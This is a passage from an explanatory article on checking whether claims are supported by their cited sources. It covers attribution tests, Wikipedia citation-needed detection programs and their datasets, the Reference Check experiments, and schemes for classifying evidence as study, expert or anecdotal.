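# Detecting whether claims in a document are backed by cited evidence

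## What it means for a claim to be backed by evidence

Encyclopedias, newspapers and scientific journals expect writers to show where their statements come from, usually with a citation, which is a footnote, link or reference number that points to an outside source. Checking a document's citations means comparing its claims with what those sources contain. Editors and reviewers do this slowly by hand, and researchers have built programs that do parts of it. They look for different kinds of faults. *Beware ‘persuasive communication devices’ when writing and reading scientific articles*, a guide to how papers mislead, separately lists statements with no citation, reliance on weak evidence, and references to irrelevant work.

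The following paragraph, which later sections use again, is invented:

> A 2021 study found that free breakfasts cut absence by 12 per cent in Rivertown's schools [1]. Dr Lena Ortiz, a paediatrician, says breakfast helps children concentrate. One mother told us her son no longer falls asleep in class. Two hundred towns now offer free school breakfasts. Every town should offer them.

Source [1], also invented, reports that absence fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools. The study had no comparison group of similar schools without breakfasts, and the paper states that the fall cannot be attributed to the breakfasts.

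Anyone checking the paragraph has to decide whether each sentence needs a citation. "Two hundred towns now run such schemes" has none but needs one, because hardly any reader would know the number. "Every town should" is a recommendation, so no citation could settle it. The checker also has to consider the kinds of evidence the paragraph offers, since a study, a doctor's opinion and one mother's story are not equally strong.

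It can be hard to tell which claim a piece of evidence supports. Dr Ortiz's comments about concentration and the mother's about sleepiness support the closing recommendation, not the 12 per cent figure. The checker also needs to be able to read the source. If [1] is behind a paywall or its link is dead, the verdict should be "unknown", not "unsupported".

The next question is whether the source supports the claim. The example's opening sentence contains four components, or statements small enough to check one at a time: absence fell, it fell by 12 per cent, it fell in Rivertown's schools generally, and the breakfasts caused the fall. Source [1] supports the first two, but only for three schools. It does not show that absence fell in Rivertown's schools generally or that the breakfasts were the cause. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which sets out graded verdicts for citations in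 scientific papers, would call this sentence "partially supported". That category covers claims that have some basis in the source but generalise too far, go beyond its scope or overstate its strength, and the scheme counts them as minor errors. "Minor" seems too mild here, because a council that relied on the sentence could pay for breakfasts expecting an effect that the study's researchers declined to claim.

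Programs divide the work in a similar way. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for scientific manuscripts, has separate stages for identifying claims, retrieving the references, locating the relevant passage and giving a verdict. Early mistakes carry through to later stages, so if the program overlooks a claim, it won't catch a bad citation attached to it.

### Support and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement s as supported by, or "attributable to", a passage P if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

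Their example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The passage doesn't give his age, but a reader would still accept that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because the test allows a little arithmetic and common knowledge. The statement must also make sense by itself. A reader can't test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

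The claim "According to source [1], free breakfasts cut absence by 12 per cent in Rivertown's schools" fails the test because [1] states that the fall cannot be attributed to the breakfasts. "According to source [1], absence fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools" passes.

A source can support a claim even if the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and they treat the quality of the source as something to measure separately. If the Rivertown researchers had misread the attendance registers and absence had never fallen, the careful sentence about three pilot schools would be false but still fully supported. Conversely, [1] would not support the original sentence even if breakfasts really do cut absence by 12 per cent across the town.

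A claim can be true even when the source cited for it does not support it. For about two decades, writers on drug-resistant infections quoted William H. Stewart, US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, as having declared it "time to close the book on infectious diseases". Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, congressional records and medical databases for the origin of the quotation. The only work they found that cited a primary source was a best-selling 1994 book, which cited a 1967 speech. The speech contains nothing resembling the quotation, and in it Stewart warned that "warning flags are still flying" over communicable disease. But many people in medicine, including a Nobel laureate, did believe that infections were beaten, which is what writers used the quotation to show. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake list other sources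 that would support this claim.

The claim that lichens dominate 8 per cent of the Earth's land spread through citations although nobody had measured the figure. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traces it to a 1974 seminar by Vernon Ahmadjian, a leading lichen researcher. Larson, who attended as a student, repeated the figure without attribution in a 1987 conference paper that was not peer-reviewed. In 1995 Ahmadjian published it and credited Larson, apparently without realising that Larson had heard it in Ahmadjian's seminar. Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited a total of 4,125 times, mostly for reasons unrelated to the figure.

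A paper that repeats the 8 per cent figure and cites Larson's article passes the "according to" test, because the article does contain the figure. The citation is faithful, but the claim has no evidence behind it. That doesn't make the claim false, since nobody knows how much land lichens dominate, and 8 per cent could turn out to be close. Some of the 76 articles also failed on support. Seventeen changed the number, and at least 18 replaced dominance with another notion such as cover or diversity.

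One response is to require that the evidence behind a cited paper hold up too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks manuscripts, downloads the cited papers, checks them for consistency, and looks up whether their own references exist. That should expose a chain that ends in a fabricated reference. It is less clear how the program would catch the lichen number, since Larson gave no reference for it.

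### Why counting citations does not help

Citations are easy to count, but the count doesn't depend on what the sources say. Adding four more footnotes to the first Rivertown sentence, each citing a general report on school meals, would raise the count from one to five without making the sentence truer or better supported. Ansorge (2026), writing as a peer reviewer in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, complains that some authors deliberately pad their reference lists to look erudite.

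Irrelevant citations may make an answer more appealing to readers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared pairs of answers written by AI systems with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model then judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285), though the reliance on correlations and model-generated labels calls for some caution. In a more encouraging experiment, described in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted an answer with one citation more than an answer with none, but they trusted five citations no more than one, and random citations less than valid ones.

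Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones hurt it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, controlling for the answers' length and content. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8. The number of citations therefore does not even predict what readers like, because more citations help with some audiences and hurt with others.

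### Wikipedia's verifiability policy

Wikipedia's rules explicitly require claims to be supported rather than true. Under its verifiability policy, as of April 2024, editors may not add something just because they are sure of it; a reliable source must have published it first. An earlier wording was blunter: "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth".

The policy requires all material to be checkable, but it requires an inline citation only for quotations, anything another editor has challenged or probably would challenge, and contentious matter about people who are living or recently dead. The cited source must "directly support" the material, which a note explains to mean that the information is explicitly present in the source. This wording is narrower than the "according to" test. A companion rule forbids editors from combining several sources to advance a new position.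 Whoever adds or restores material must find the source for it.

Editors who find a problem can remove the text or tag it. "Citation needed" marks a statement with no source, and "failed verification" marks a statement whose cited source does not contain it. Editors use "verification needed" to request that someone check the source. In the Rivertown paragraph, an editor would tag the claim about two hundred towns "citation needed" and, after reading [1], would tag the opening sentence "failed verification".

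In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) counted more than 350,000 Wikipedia articles with at least one "citation needed" tag in February 2019 and suspected that many more deserved one. Editors add tags when they notice a problem, so an article may lack a tag only because nobody has checked it.

### Who does the checking

Wikipedia's editors now find citations that pass a link check but don't support the text. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the volunteers who clean up AI-written articles, describes an AI-written passage in the entry on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, that cited German and French sources. Both sources were real but off topic, and the French one dealt with a different organism. One volunteer has made a program to help compare claims with sources, but Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the clean-up project, says it still makes mistakes.

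According to Ansorge, journal publishers' software mainly confirms that a cited work exists, has a valid identifier and appears in an index. It cannot detect whether the author has distorted the work's conclusions. Unpaid reviewers have to check that, often with ten days or two weeks for an article with fifty or more references, so most citations go unchecked. *Telephone Games* reports one count from psychology in which 9.5 per cent of citing claims completely mischaracterised the earlier findings.

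Fact-checkers want to know whether the claim is true, so they can look beyond the cited source. A fact-checker who doubts the claim about Rivertown could ignore [1] and ask the town for its attendance figures. If a citation doesn't support the claim, the fact-checker has reason to look for other evidence, but the claim may still be true.

A newer group of users scores web text in bulk, mostly to choose training material for language models. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released over three billion document annotations, made by small models that label each text on 18 properties. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a model writes a short critique of each document and scores it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, one of which combines the density of facts with their accuracy. The procedure has no step for opening a source, so a high score on that dimension means that the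 text looks accurate to the model. The Rivertown paragraph might score fairly well because it mentions a study, a percentage and a paediatrician.

### How researchers measure a checker

Suppose a program checks 100 citations, of which 10 are faulty. It flags 12, and 6 of those are faulty. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right just as often, 90 times out of 100.

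**Precision** is the share of flagged items that are faulty. Here it is 6 out of 12, or 0.5, so half the flags an editor checks would be false alarms.

**Recall** is the share of faulty items that the program flags. Here it flags 6 out of 10, so recall is 0.6 and the other four stay in the document.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.55 here. It is low when either number is low, so a program cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

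**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits programs that give each citation a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty citation scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Two faulty and three sound citations make six pairs of one faulty and one sound citation. If the faulty citation scores higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

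**Kappa** measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, which matters because human labels usually serve as the answer key. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each call 10 of 100 citations faulty and agree on 90 of the 100, kappa is only 0.44, because they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance.

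## Finding the sentences that need a citation

Wikipedia's policy calls for a citation on any claim that another editor would probably challenge, but editors disagree about which claims those are. Some have argued that the statement "the sky is blue" needs a citation, and others that it doesn't. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych et al., 2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. Wikipedia receives about six edits a second, so volunteers cannot tag every sentence that needs a citation by hand.

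Citation-need detection programs identify the sentences in a document that should have a citation. They don't open any sources, so they can't check whether a citation supports its sentence.

### Reasons for citing and for not citing

Redi and colleagues wanted a list of the reasons why editors ask for citations. The "citation needed" tag has a box where an editor can give a reason, so they took the text of that box from more than 200,000 tags and grouped it by similarity. The results were no use because editors had filled the box with dates, complaints about broken links and very general remarks.

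"Citation Needed" (Redi et al., 2019) condensed the guidelines linked from the verifiability policy in the English, French and Italian Wikipedias into 28 rules. Then 36 editors recruited from the three communities read featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors rate most highly, with the citation markers removed. They decided whether each highlighted sentence needed a citation and wrote down why. The resulting list has eight reasons for citing and five for not citing.

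A sentence needs a citation if it contains:

- a direct quotation or a close paraphrase of a source
- statistics or data
- a surprising or potentially controversial claim, such as a conspiracy theory
- a claim about someone's subjective opinion
- a claim about someone's private life, such as a date of birth
- a technical or scientific claim
- a general or historical fact that is not common knowledge
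- anything else that needs one, with the reason written out

It does not need one if:

- it contains only common knowledge
- it is in the lead section (the introduction) and the article cites the same content further down
- it describes the plot or characters of the book or film that the article is about
- the paragraph or article has already cited its claims elsewhere
- some other reason applies, again written out

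By these criteria, four of the five Rivertown sentences need a citation. The opening sentence contains a statistic and a scientific claim, and it has a footnote. Dr Ortiz's remark is a reported opinion, so a reader should be able to find out where she gave it. The mother's story is reported speech about a child's private life. She told the writer directly and the interview is unpublished, so no citation could make the story acceptable on Wikipedia, though a newspaper would accept the interview as the source. The claim about two hundred towns is a statistic. The closing recommendation meets none of the criteria, because the opinion category covers only reports of what somebody thinks, but a Wikipedia editor would probably delete it.

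The list of eight reasons for citing seems to cover most cases. When Redi and colleagues gave it to 35 English-speaking editors as a drop-down menu, few chose "other", and about 80 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation were historical facts, quotations or scientific claims. Paid online workers given the same list agreed with one another about 63 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 12.5 per cent. Many disagreements between workers and editors arose because a sentence fitted two categories. For example, a sentence about a law that made the US Treasury buy 4.5 million ounces of silver a month was historical to the editors and statistical to the workers.

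A program trained to identify why a sentence needs a citation did badly. Its F1 was about 0.6 for historical and scientific claims, 0.20 for statistics and 0.04 for controversial claims. Numbers are easy to spot, but the program had to choose one reason for each sentence, and many sentences with numbers are also historical or scientific, which may explain the low score for statistics.

Ordinary readers agree only loosely with Wikipedia editors about which sentences need a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should have a citation. They chose medical sentences most often. They chose sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed" only 58.7 per cent of the time, less often than sentences that contained a number (61.9 per cent). Only one person judged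 each pair, so the experiment can't show how often two readers would agree.

### Citation need and check-worthiness

Fact-checkers have a similar problem. They cannot investigate every sentence of a televised debate, so they look for "check-worthy" ones. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020) defines a check-worthy statement broadly, as one that makes a checkable assertion about the world.

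Claims worth fact-checking overlap with claims that need a citation, but they are not the same. A footballer's date of birth needs a citation on Wikipedia, though few fact-checkers would spend much time on it. The opening sentence of the Rivertown paragraph already has a citation, so a program that looks for missing citations would not flag it, but a fact-checker should probably start there because the 12 per cent figure might persuade a council to spend money.

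Redi and colleagues tested whether a program trained on Wikipedia could pick out sentences for fact-checkers. They ran it on two collections of sentences from televised British and American political debates, which annotators had marked according to whether fact-checkers should verify them. The program failed, labelling most of the sentences as needing no citation. It had not been trained on spoken argument, which is very different from encyclopedia prose.

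Wright and Augenstein tried one method on Wikipedia's missing citations, rumours on Twitter and claims in political speeches. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) reports that it worked for two of the three, with better results than earlier systems. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, uses the existing labels on sentences that people have marked and treats unmarked sentences as unknown. This is sensible on Wikipedia, where a sentence may lack a citation because it doesn't need one or because nobody has added one yet.

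### Labels taken from featured articles

A program that learns from examples needs thousands of sentences labelled "needs a citation" or "needs none". Labelling that many by hand would take editors a very long time, so researchers take the labels from Wikipedia's featured articles, which must have inline citations "where appropriate". If editors have applied this standard properly, whether a sentence has a citation shows whether it needs one.

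The difficulty is what to do with an uncited sentence in a paragraph that has a citation somewhere else. Three datasets deal with it in three ways. The first is the 2019 dataset by Redi and colleagues, and the second, from March 2026, is by Baigutanova and colleagues. The third, from May 2026, comes from Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, and covers 18 languages. If the Rivertown paragraph appeared in a featured article, the three rules would label it as follows:

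| Dataset | Labelled "needs a citation" | Labelled "needs none" | The Rivertown paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sentences with their own citation | Sentences in a paragraph with no citations | The opening sentence needs a citation; the other four are left out |
| March 2026 | Sentences with their own citation | All other sentences | The opening sentence needs a citation; the other four need none |
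| May 2026 | Sentences with their own citation or in a paragraph that has one | Sentences in a paragraph with no citations | All five need a citation |

The March rule wrongly labels the claim about two hundred towns as needing no source, and a program trained on its labels learns that error. The May rule labels that claim correctly, but it wrongly labels "Every town should offer them" as needing a source. The 2019 rule avoids both errors but discards four sentences out of five.

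All three rules in the table mislabel sentences when one citation supports several paragraphs. In the German article on the city of Augsburg, the section on rivers and lakes has six paragraphs and a single citation at the end, which appears to support all six. All three rules would label the first five paragraphs as needing no citation. Quaremba and colleagues found several such cases while investigating why their programs did poorly on German. They considered counting everything before such a citation as cited, but that would fail too, because a closing citation sometimes covers only its own paragraph. A later section deals with the problem of working out which sentences a citation covers.

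Many German articles list their sources at the end without tying them to particular sentences. Baigutanova and colleagues found that in the typical German featured article only 23 per cent of sentences have a citation, compared with 40 to 57 per cent in the other nine languages they studied. Under the March rule, a German sentence based on a book listed at the end looks the same as one that needs no source.

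Editors usually leave lead sections uncited because the body of the article repeats and cites the same facts. In the 2019 data, being in the lead was by far the best sign that a featured-article sentence had no citation (its correlation with having one was −0.62). Among words, the best predictor was "say", whose correlation with having a citation was only 0.11. A program can therefore score well by learning that introductions have no footnotes. That rule is useless for an essay or a report, where a claim in the introduction may not reappear with a source. Quaremba and colleagues removed lead sections from their data.

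Removing them left few English sentences with the label "needs none", because English featured articles have hardly any paragraphs without a citation outside the lead. Fewer than 2 per cent of the English sentences in the May dataset carry that label (20,824 out of about 1.16 million), and many of those may be plot summaries. The two examples that Quaremba and colleagues print come from the articles on the films *Avatar* and *Aliens*, and both retell the story. The English sentences with and without citations also differ more in topic than those in most of the other languages. A program tested on this material may therefore be doing little more than distinguishing film plots from other text.

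### Why a score of 0.90 can be worse than 0.70

The best programs reach about 0.90 on the 2019 dataset and on the English part of the May 2026 dataset. They reach about 0.70 on the March 2026 dataset, and much of that gap comes from the labels.

The 2019 and May rules take their "needs none" examples only from paragraphs without citations, so these examples tend to come from different parts of an article, or different kinds of article, than the sentences that need a citation. The March rule also includes uncited sentences right beside cited ones. These are much harder to tell apart from the cited sentences, and many are mislabeled, as with the two hundred towns. The studies also average over different languages and use different measures. The 0.90 is an F1 in one study and an accuracy in the other, while the March study mainly reports AUC.

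Baigutanova and colleagues ran the 2019 program on the English part of their own test data. Its F1 fell from about 0.90 to 0.49, and its AUC was 0.650, where guessing would give 0.5. Changes to articles in the intervening years may explain some of the fall, but the test data were also labelled by a different rule from the one the program had learned.

### The 2019 network and the human editors

Redi and colleagues built a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. An attention mechanism gives some words more weight than others. In a reported opinion, "claimed" might get the most weight. A second network processes the title of the section containing the sentence, and a final layer combines the two outputs to predict whether the sentence needs a citation. The researchers trained the model on half of 20,000 featured-article sentences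 and tested it on the rest.

The program reached an F1 of 0.904, while individual editors, judging featured-article sentences with the citation markers removed, reached 0.766. The editors scored 0.978 on sentences that have a citation in the published article and 0.608 on sentences that don't. They recognised almost every cited sentence but also asked for citations in many places where the article had none, and those requests were counted as mistakes. The program's higher score therefore probably doesn't mean that it is better than people at deciding what needs a citation.

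Some of the editors' disagreements with the articles may have been mistakes. Editors who could not see the citation markers could not tell whether an article had cited the same fact earlier, so one of the five reasons for not citing was almost impossible to apply. In other cases, the editor may have been right and the article may have had too few citations. The comparison cannot distinguish between these cases. It measures how well the editors and the program predict where featured articles have footnotes, a task the program had been trained to do on 10,000 examples.

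Redi and colleagues suggest that a program trained on featured articles might learn a collective judgement that no single editor has, because it sees thousands of decisions about sourcing that many editors have argued over. This is plausible for common knowledge, where one person's sense of what everybody knows is unreliable, but less so for lead sections, where the program only has to learn a convention.

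### The program Wikimedia uses

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has deployed the March 2026 program. The program had to return an answer within half a second, and the Foundation's servers for this kind of program had no graphics processors, the chips that usually run language models.

The program is a fine-tuned classifier, meaning that its makers took an existing language model and trained it further on labelled examples of this one task. The starting point was a compact multilingual version of BERT, a model that Google researchers introduced several years earlier. For each sentence the program receives five pieces of information:

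- the language
- the title of the section
- the sentence
- the sentence before it
- the sentence after it

Context matters a good deal, since AUC was 0.111 lower with the sentence alone. This fits the list of reasons, because whether a sentence needs a citation often depends on the text around it.

Baigutanova and colleagues trained a model to find sentences that need a citation, using 100,000 sentences in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They tested it on 30,000 sentences in those languages and five more. The compressed version they deployed has an AUC of 0.750 and takes 23 milliseconds per sentence, while the most accurate version they tried reached 0.777 and took 101 milliseconds. The small loss of accuracy seems reasonable for a fourfold gain in speed, since a long article may contain hundreds of uncited sentences.

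Still, a score of 0.750 is modest. The test had equal numbers of cited and uncited sentences. The program's recall was 0.743 and its precision was 0.655, so about a third of the sentences it flagged were ones that featured-article editors had left uncited. Some of those flags were probably correct, given what the March rule does to sentences like the one about two hundred towns.

The program scored well above the 2019 network's 0.650, but the comparison was not quite fair because only the program had been trained on labels made by the same rule as the test labels.

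When deployed, the program checks only uncited sentences and assumes that every existing citation is sound. Its results are used to calculate a reference need score for the whole article, which a later section covers.

### Eighteen languages and a test on ordinary articles

Quaremba and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with general models that were only prompted. The fine-tuned models included three with about 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and some much smaller relatives of BERT. For each language, they trained on 5,000 sentences and tested on 500, half with each label. The general models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each tested with a short prompt and a longer one that included most of the 2019 list of reasons. Some runs also included a few worked examples.

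On English, the best fine-tuned models were right 89.65 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 82 per cent of the time at best. Across all 18 languages, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70 to 71 per cent, while the best averages for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were 61.6 and 62.9 per cent. The old multilingual BERT had the highest average, 71.3 per cent, perhaps because it was trained entirely on Wikipedia.

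Models identify sentences that need a citation much more accurately in English than in other languages, and language alone does not explain the gap. Quaremba and colleagues trained models only on English and tested them on translations of the English test sentences, where accuracy reached 87 per cent. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower on sentences from the target languages' own Wikipedias. Since the models could handle the translations, the drop came from differences in the articles' subjects and citation habits.

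Featured articles are a tiny and untypical part of Wikipedia, so the researchers also tested one of their fine-tuned models on 100 sentences from randomly chosen articles in each of six languages. Its accuracy on the English sentences was only 62.63 per cent, but rose to 86.87 per cent after they corrected the labels by hand.

The rise shows how badly the labelling rule works on ordinary articles. Half the sample was meant to need citations and half was not, but after correction only 14 of the 99 usable English sentences needed none. At least 35 of the about 50 sentences that the rule had labelled as needing no citation did need one, which editors had never added.

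Quaremba and colleagues' corrected figures don't support their conclusion that their models carry over well to ordinary articles. Since 85 of the 99 English sentences needed a citation, a program that flagged every sentence would have been right 85.9 per cent of the time, just one sentence fewer than the model. In the other five languages it would have been much more accurate than the model, scoring 89 per cent against 70 in Italian, for instance. Outside lead sections, then, it is hard to improve on guessing that every sentence in an ordinary article needs a citation, and accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a program does so. It would be more useful to know how many of the 14 English sentences that didn't need a citation the model recognised.

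### Do fine-tuned models still beat general ones?

They do on the published scores, but those scores measure agreement with the labels, and by that standard general models seem to err mostly by flagging too many sentences. With the longer prompt and no examples, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 50.4 per cent and an F1 of 0.663 on Dutch. On a balanced test of 500 sentences, this implies that it flagged about 97 per cent of them. The same calculation for English gives about 90 false alarms, and about 7 missed sentences out of the 250 labelled as needing a citation. The human editors in 2019 erred in the same direction.

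A model that asks for too many citations would be annoying to use on a well-edited article, but it might be about right on an ordinary one, given that 85 of 99 English sentences turned out to need a citation. Quaremba and colleagues ran only a fine-tuned model on the hand-corrected sentences, so GPT-5.2's performance on them is unknown.

Baigutanova and colleagues also tested general language models, and the best had an AUC of 0.619, far below that of their own program. But they tested only models that Wikimedia might one day be able to run. These were open versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and several were already two years old when the results appeared.

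Ando and Harada's experiment uses people's preferences as the answer key instead of featured-article labels. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same sentence as the human participant about 61 per cent of the time, and the best of the 11 models, a DeepSeek model, did so 62.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models favoured sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed" more than people did. GPT-5 picked them 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for people. Ando and Harada suspect that the models learned the tags from Wikipedia pages in their training data. Several models also picked sentences with numbers or personal names less often than people did, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within a percentage point of the human rate for numbers.

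Further training on people's choices improved agreement by about 10 per cent for three of the five models that Ando and Harada retrained. It did nothing for the other two, one of which was the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

In these comparisons, fine-tuned models were better than general models up to GPT-5.2 at reproducing where featured articles place their citations, and they cost far less to run. None of the comparisons includes a general model released in 2026. It is still unclear whether fine-tuned models are better at judging which sentences need a citation.

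Cost may also matter less now. The Wikimedia Foundation's public planning page *Q1 FY2026-27 Milestone 1* sets the goal of serving two mid-sized general models from the Qwen3 family on the Foundation's own platform, where volunteers could experiment with them.

### Prompting writers before they publish

All these programs inspect existing text. Wikipedia also has a tool called Reference Check, which catches missing citations as people write and needs no language model. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) describes the first version, which prompts people who have no account or have made 100 or fewer edits. If they try to save more than 50 characters of new text without a reference, the tool invites them to add one, and they can decline by choosing a reason.

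Counting characters seems a crude way to decide when to prompt for a reference, because a plot summary would trigger the prompt but a wrong date slipped into a sentence would not. Still, only 6.6 per cent of contributors dismissed the prompt on the ground that their text needed no reference, though newcomers may not be the best judges of that. The check missed 1.8 per cent of edits that Wikimedia's software classes as "new content", so small changes don't count as misses.

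The 2024 experiment ran on 11 Wikipedias, not including the English one, and randomly assigned half the contributors to the version with the prompt. It measured the share of new-content edits that included a new reference and were not undone by another editor within 48 hours. Wikimedia calls edits that last that long "constructive". The share was 42.4 per cent in the group with the prompt and 19 per cent in the control group.

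English Wikipedia had its own trial of Reference Check in late 2025, aimed at newcomers who use the visual editor, an editing screen that works like a word processor. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* gives the results for 8 November to 8 December. The share of new-content edits that were constructive and included a new reference was 56.3 per cent in the control group and 68.3 per cent in the group assigned to Reference Check. The relative gain was larger on phones, where the share rose from 22.0 to 47.8 per cent, than on desktop computers, where it rose from 60.5 to 70.6 per cent.

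These figures include everyone in each group, whether or not they saw the prompt, so they are the safest estimate of the effect of turning the tool on. The effect looks much larger among edits that met the conditions for the prompt. On desktop, 30.7 per cent of these constructive edits had a new reference without the prompt, and 68.2 per cent had one with it. The English results are hard to compare with those from 2024 because the control groups started from very different levels and the Foundation had changed how it records edits.

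The prompt led some people to abandon their edits. Of the desktop edits that reached the point where the prompt appeared or would have appeared, 94.0 per cent were published in the control group and 87.6 per cent with Reference Check. On phones the figures were 74.1 and 69.4 per cent. This loss is too small to explain much of the main result. If people without a source gave up, the share of published edits with references would rise even though nobody had added one. But even if every desktop edit lost to the prompt had lacked a reference, that share would have risen only from 30.7 per cent to about 33.

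Other editors also undid fewer edits when the prompt had appeared. The rate fell from 24.5 to 22.1 per cent on desktop computers and from 43.6 to 33.3 per cent on phones, though under the most cautious statistical model the result could still be due to chance. The Foundation decided to turn on Reference Check by default for newcomers to English Wikipedia.

The experiment did not test whether the new references supported the text. The Wikimedia Foundation anticipated that newcomers might add unreliable references, and it chose a rise in the number of edits undone by other editors as the warning sign. Adding a link to any real page counted as a success unless someone undid the edit within 48 hours, so the real but off-topic sources in the beetle article would probably have counted as successes too.

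## Classifying the kind of evidence offered

Besides its one cited study, the Rivertown paragraph offers a doctor's opinion and a mother's story in favour of free breakfasts. A councillor reading it might want to know how much of the case rests on research rather than on what two people said.

Classifying evidence by type is one of the smaller tasks in argument mining, a branch of language processing. Argument-mining programs find the claims in a document and the statements offered in support, then match each statement to the claim it supports. Much of the early work dealt with legal documents, where people set out their arguments explicitly. Researchers have since moved on to student essays, Wikipedia, newspapers and social media. A program that classifies evidence uses only the document's text, so it can recognise a sentence that reports a study but cannot determine whether the study exists.

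### Study, expert and anecdotal evidence

Several later schemes build on one from Project Debater, IBM's attempt to make a program that could debate people. Rinott, Dankin and colleagues (2015), in *Show Me Your Evidence*, distinguish three types:

- **Study**: findings from a quantitative analysis of data, whether the text gives the numbers or only the conclusion
- **Expert**: testimony from a person, group or organisation with known expertise or authority on the topic
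- **Anecdotal**: an account of an episode that centres on particular people or has a clear place or time

Their examples concern the claim that performance-enhancing drugs can harm athletes' health. A study of 320 athletes that found more mood disorders among steroid users than in a control group is study evidence. The International Agency for Research on Cancer's classification of these steroids as probably carcinogenic is expert evidence. An Olympic champion's miscarriages after drug use are anecdotal evidence. The sentence "Doping can ultimately damage your health" is not evidence, because it only repeats the claim.

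The researchers collected 547 Wikipedia articles on 58 debate topics. Five annotators read each article and marked the passages that supported a given claim. Five others then accepted or rejected each passage and chose its type. A passage counted as evidence if most of the second group accepted it, and it received every type that at least three chose, so it could have more than one type. The 39 topics used for training and testing contained 3,057 pieces of evidence. Of these, 1,896 were labeled expert, 1,018 study and 382 anecdotal.

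When an article contained study evidence for a claim, that evidence made up only about 2 per cent of the article's sentences.

Rinott and colleagues trained a separate version of their program for each type of evidence. Each version first cuts every paragraph into runs of one, two or three sentences, which gives 12 candidates for a five-sentence paragraph. It scores each candidate on whether it makes sense by itself and on whether it resembles evidence of the type in question. It judges resemblance by surface clues, which for expert evidence include words such as "economist" and "court", or a name followed within about ten words by a verb such as "believe". The program averages the two scores, chooses the best set of candidates that don't overlap, and keeps the top 15 per cent. It then ranks those by how well they fit the claim, which the next section covers. Finally, it decides which claims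 have good enough candidates to show to a user.

They scored the ranked suggestions by mean reciprocal rank. A claim scores 1 if the first suggestion is correct, 1/2 if the first correct one comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and the program's score is the average across claims. For claims known to have evidence of the right type, the scores were 0.41 for expert, 0.37 for study and 0.18 for anecdotal evidence. When the program also had to decide which claims had any evidence, the scores fell to 0.34, 0.25 and 0.04. The program did worst on anecdotal evidence partly because it had few examples to learn from, with only 151 claims having evidence of that type.

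Four years later, IBM researchers worked around the scarcity by searching far more text. *Corpus Wide Argument Mining* (Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019) looked for study and expert evidence, but not anecdotes, in about 400 million newspaper and journal articles. The queries matched patterns of words. One pattern was a research word, then "that", then the topic, then an emotionally loaded word. It matches sentences such as "research warns that gambling is a public health issue with potential for harm".

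About 30 per cent of the sentences that the queries found were evidence. Crowd workers labelled the 40 sentences that an early classifier ranked highest for each topic and type of evidence. The researchers retrained the classifier on these labels and repeated the cycle until they had 198,457 labelled sentences. Each round therefore concentrated on sentences that the previous version had wrongly ranked as evidence. On 100 new topics, the best classifier reached a precision of 0.95 among its top 40 sentences per topic.

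That result is impressive for a debater who needs a few good quotations, but the classifier is less dependable for someone checking a single document, who needs a label for every piece of evidence in it. When Ein-Dor and colleagues ran it on argumentative sentences from someone else's dataset and examined 20 that it had accepted, only 14 were study or expert evidence.

### Other ways of dividing evidence

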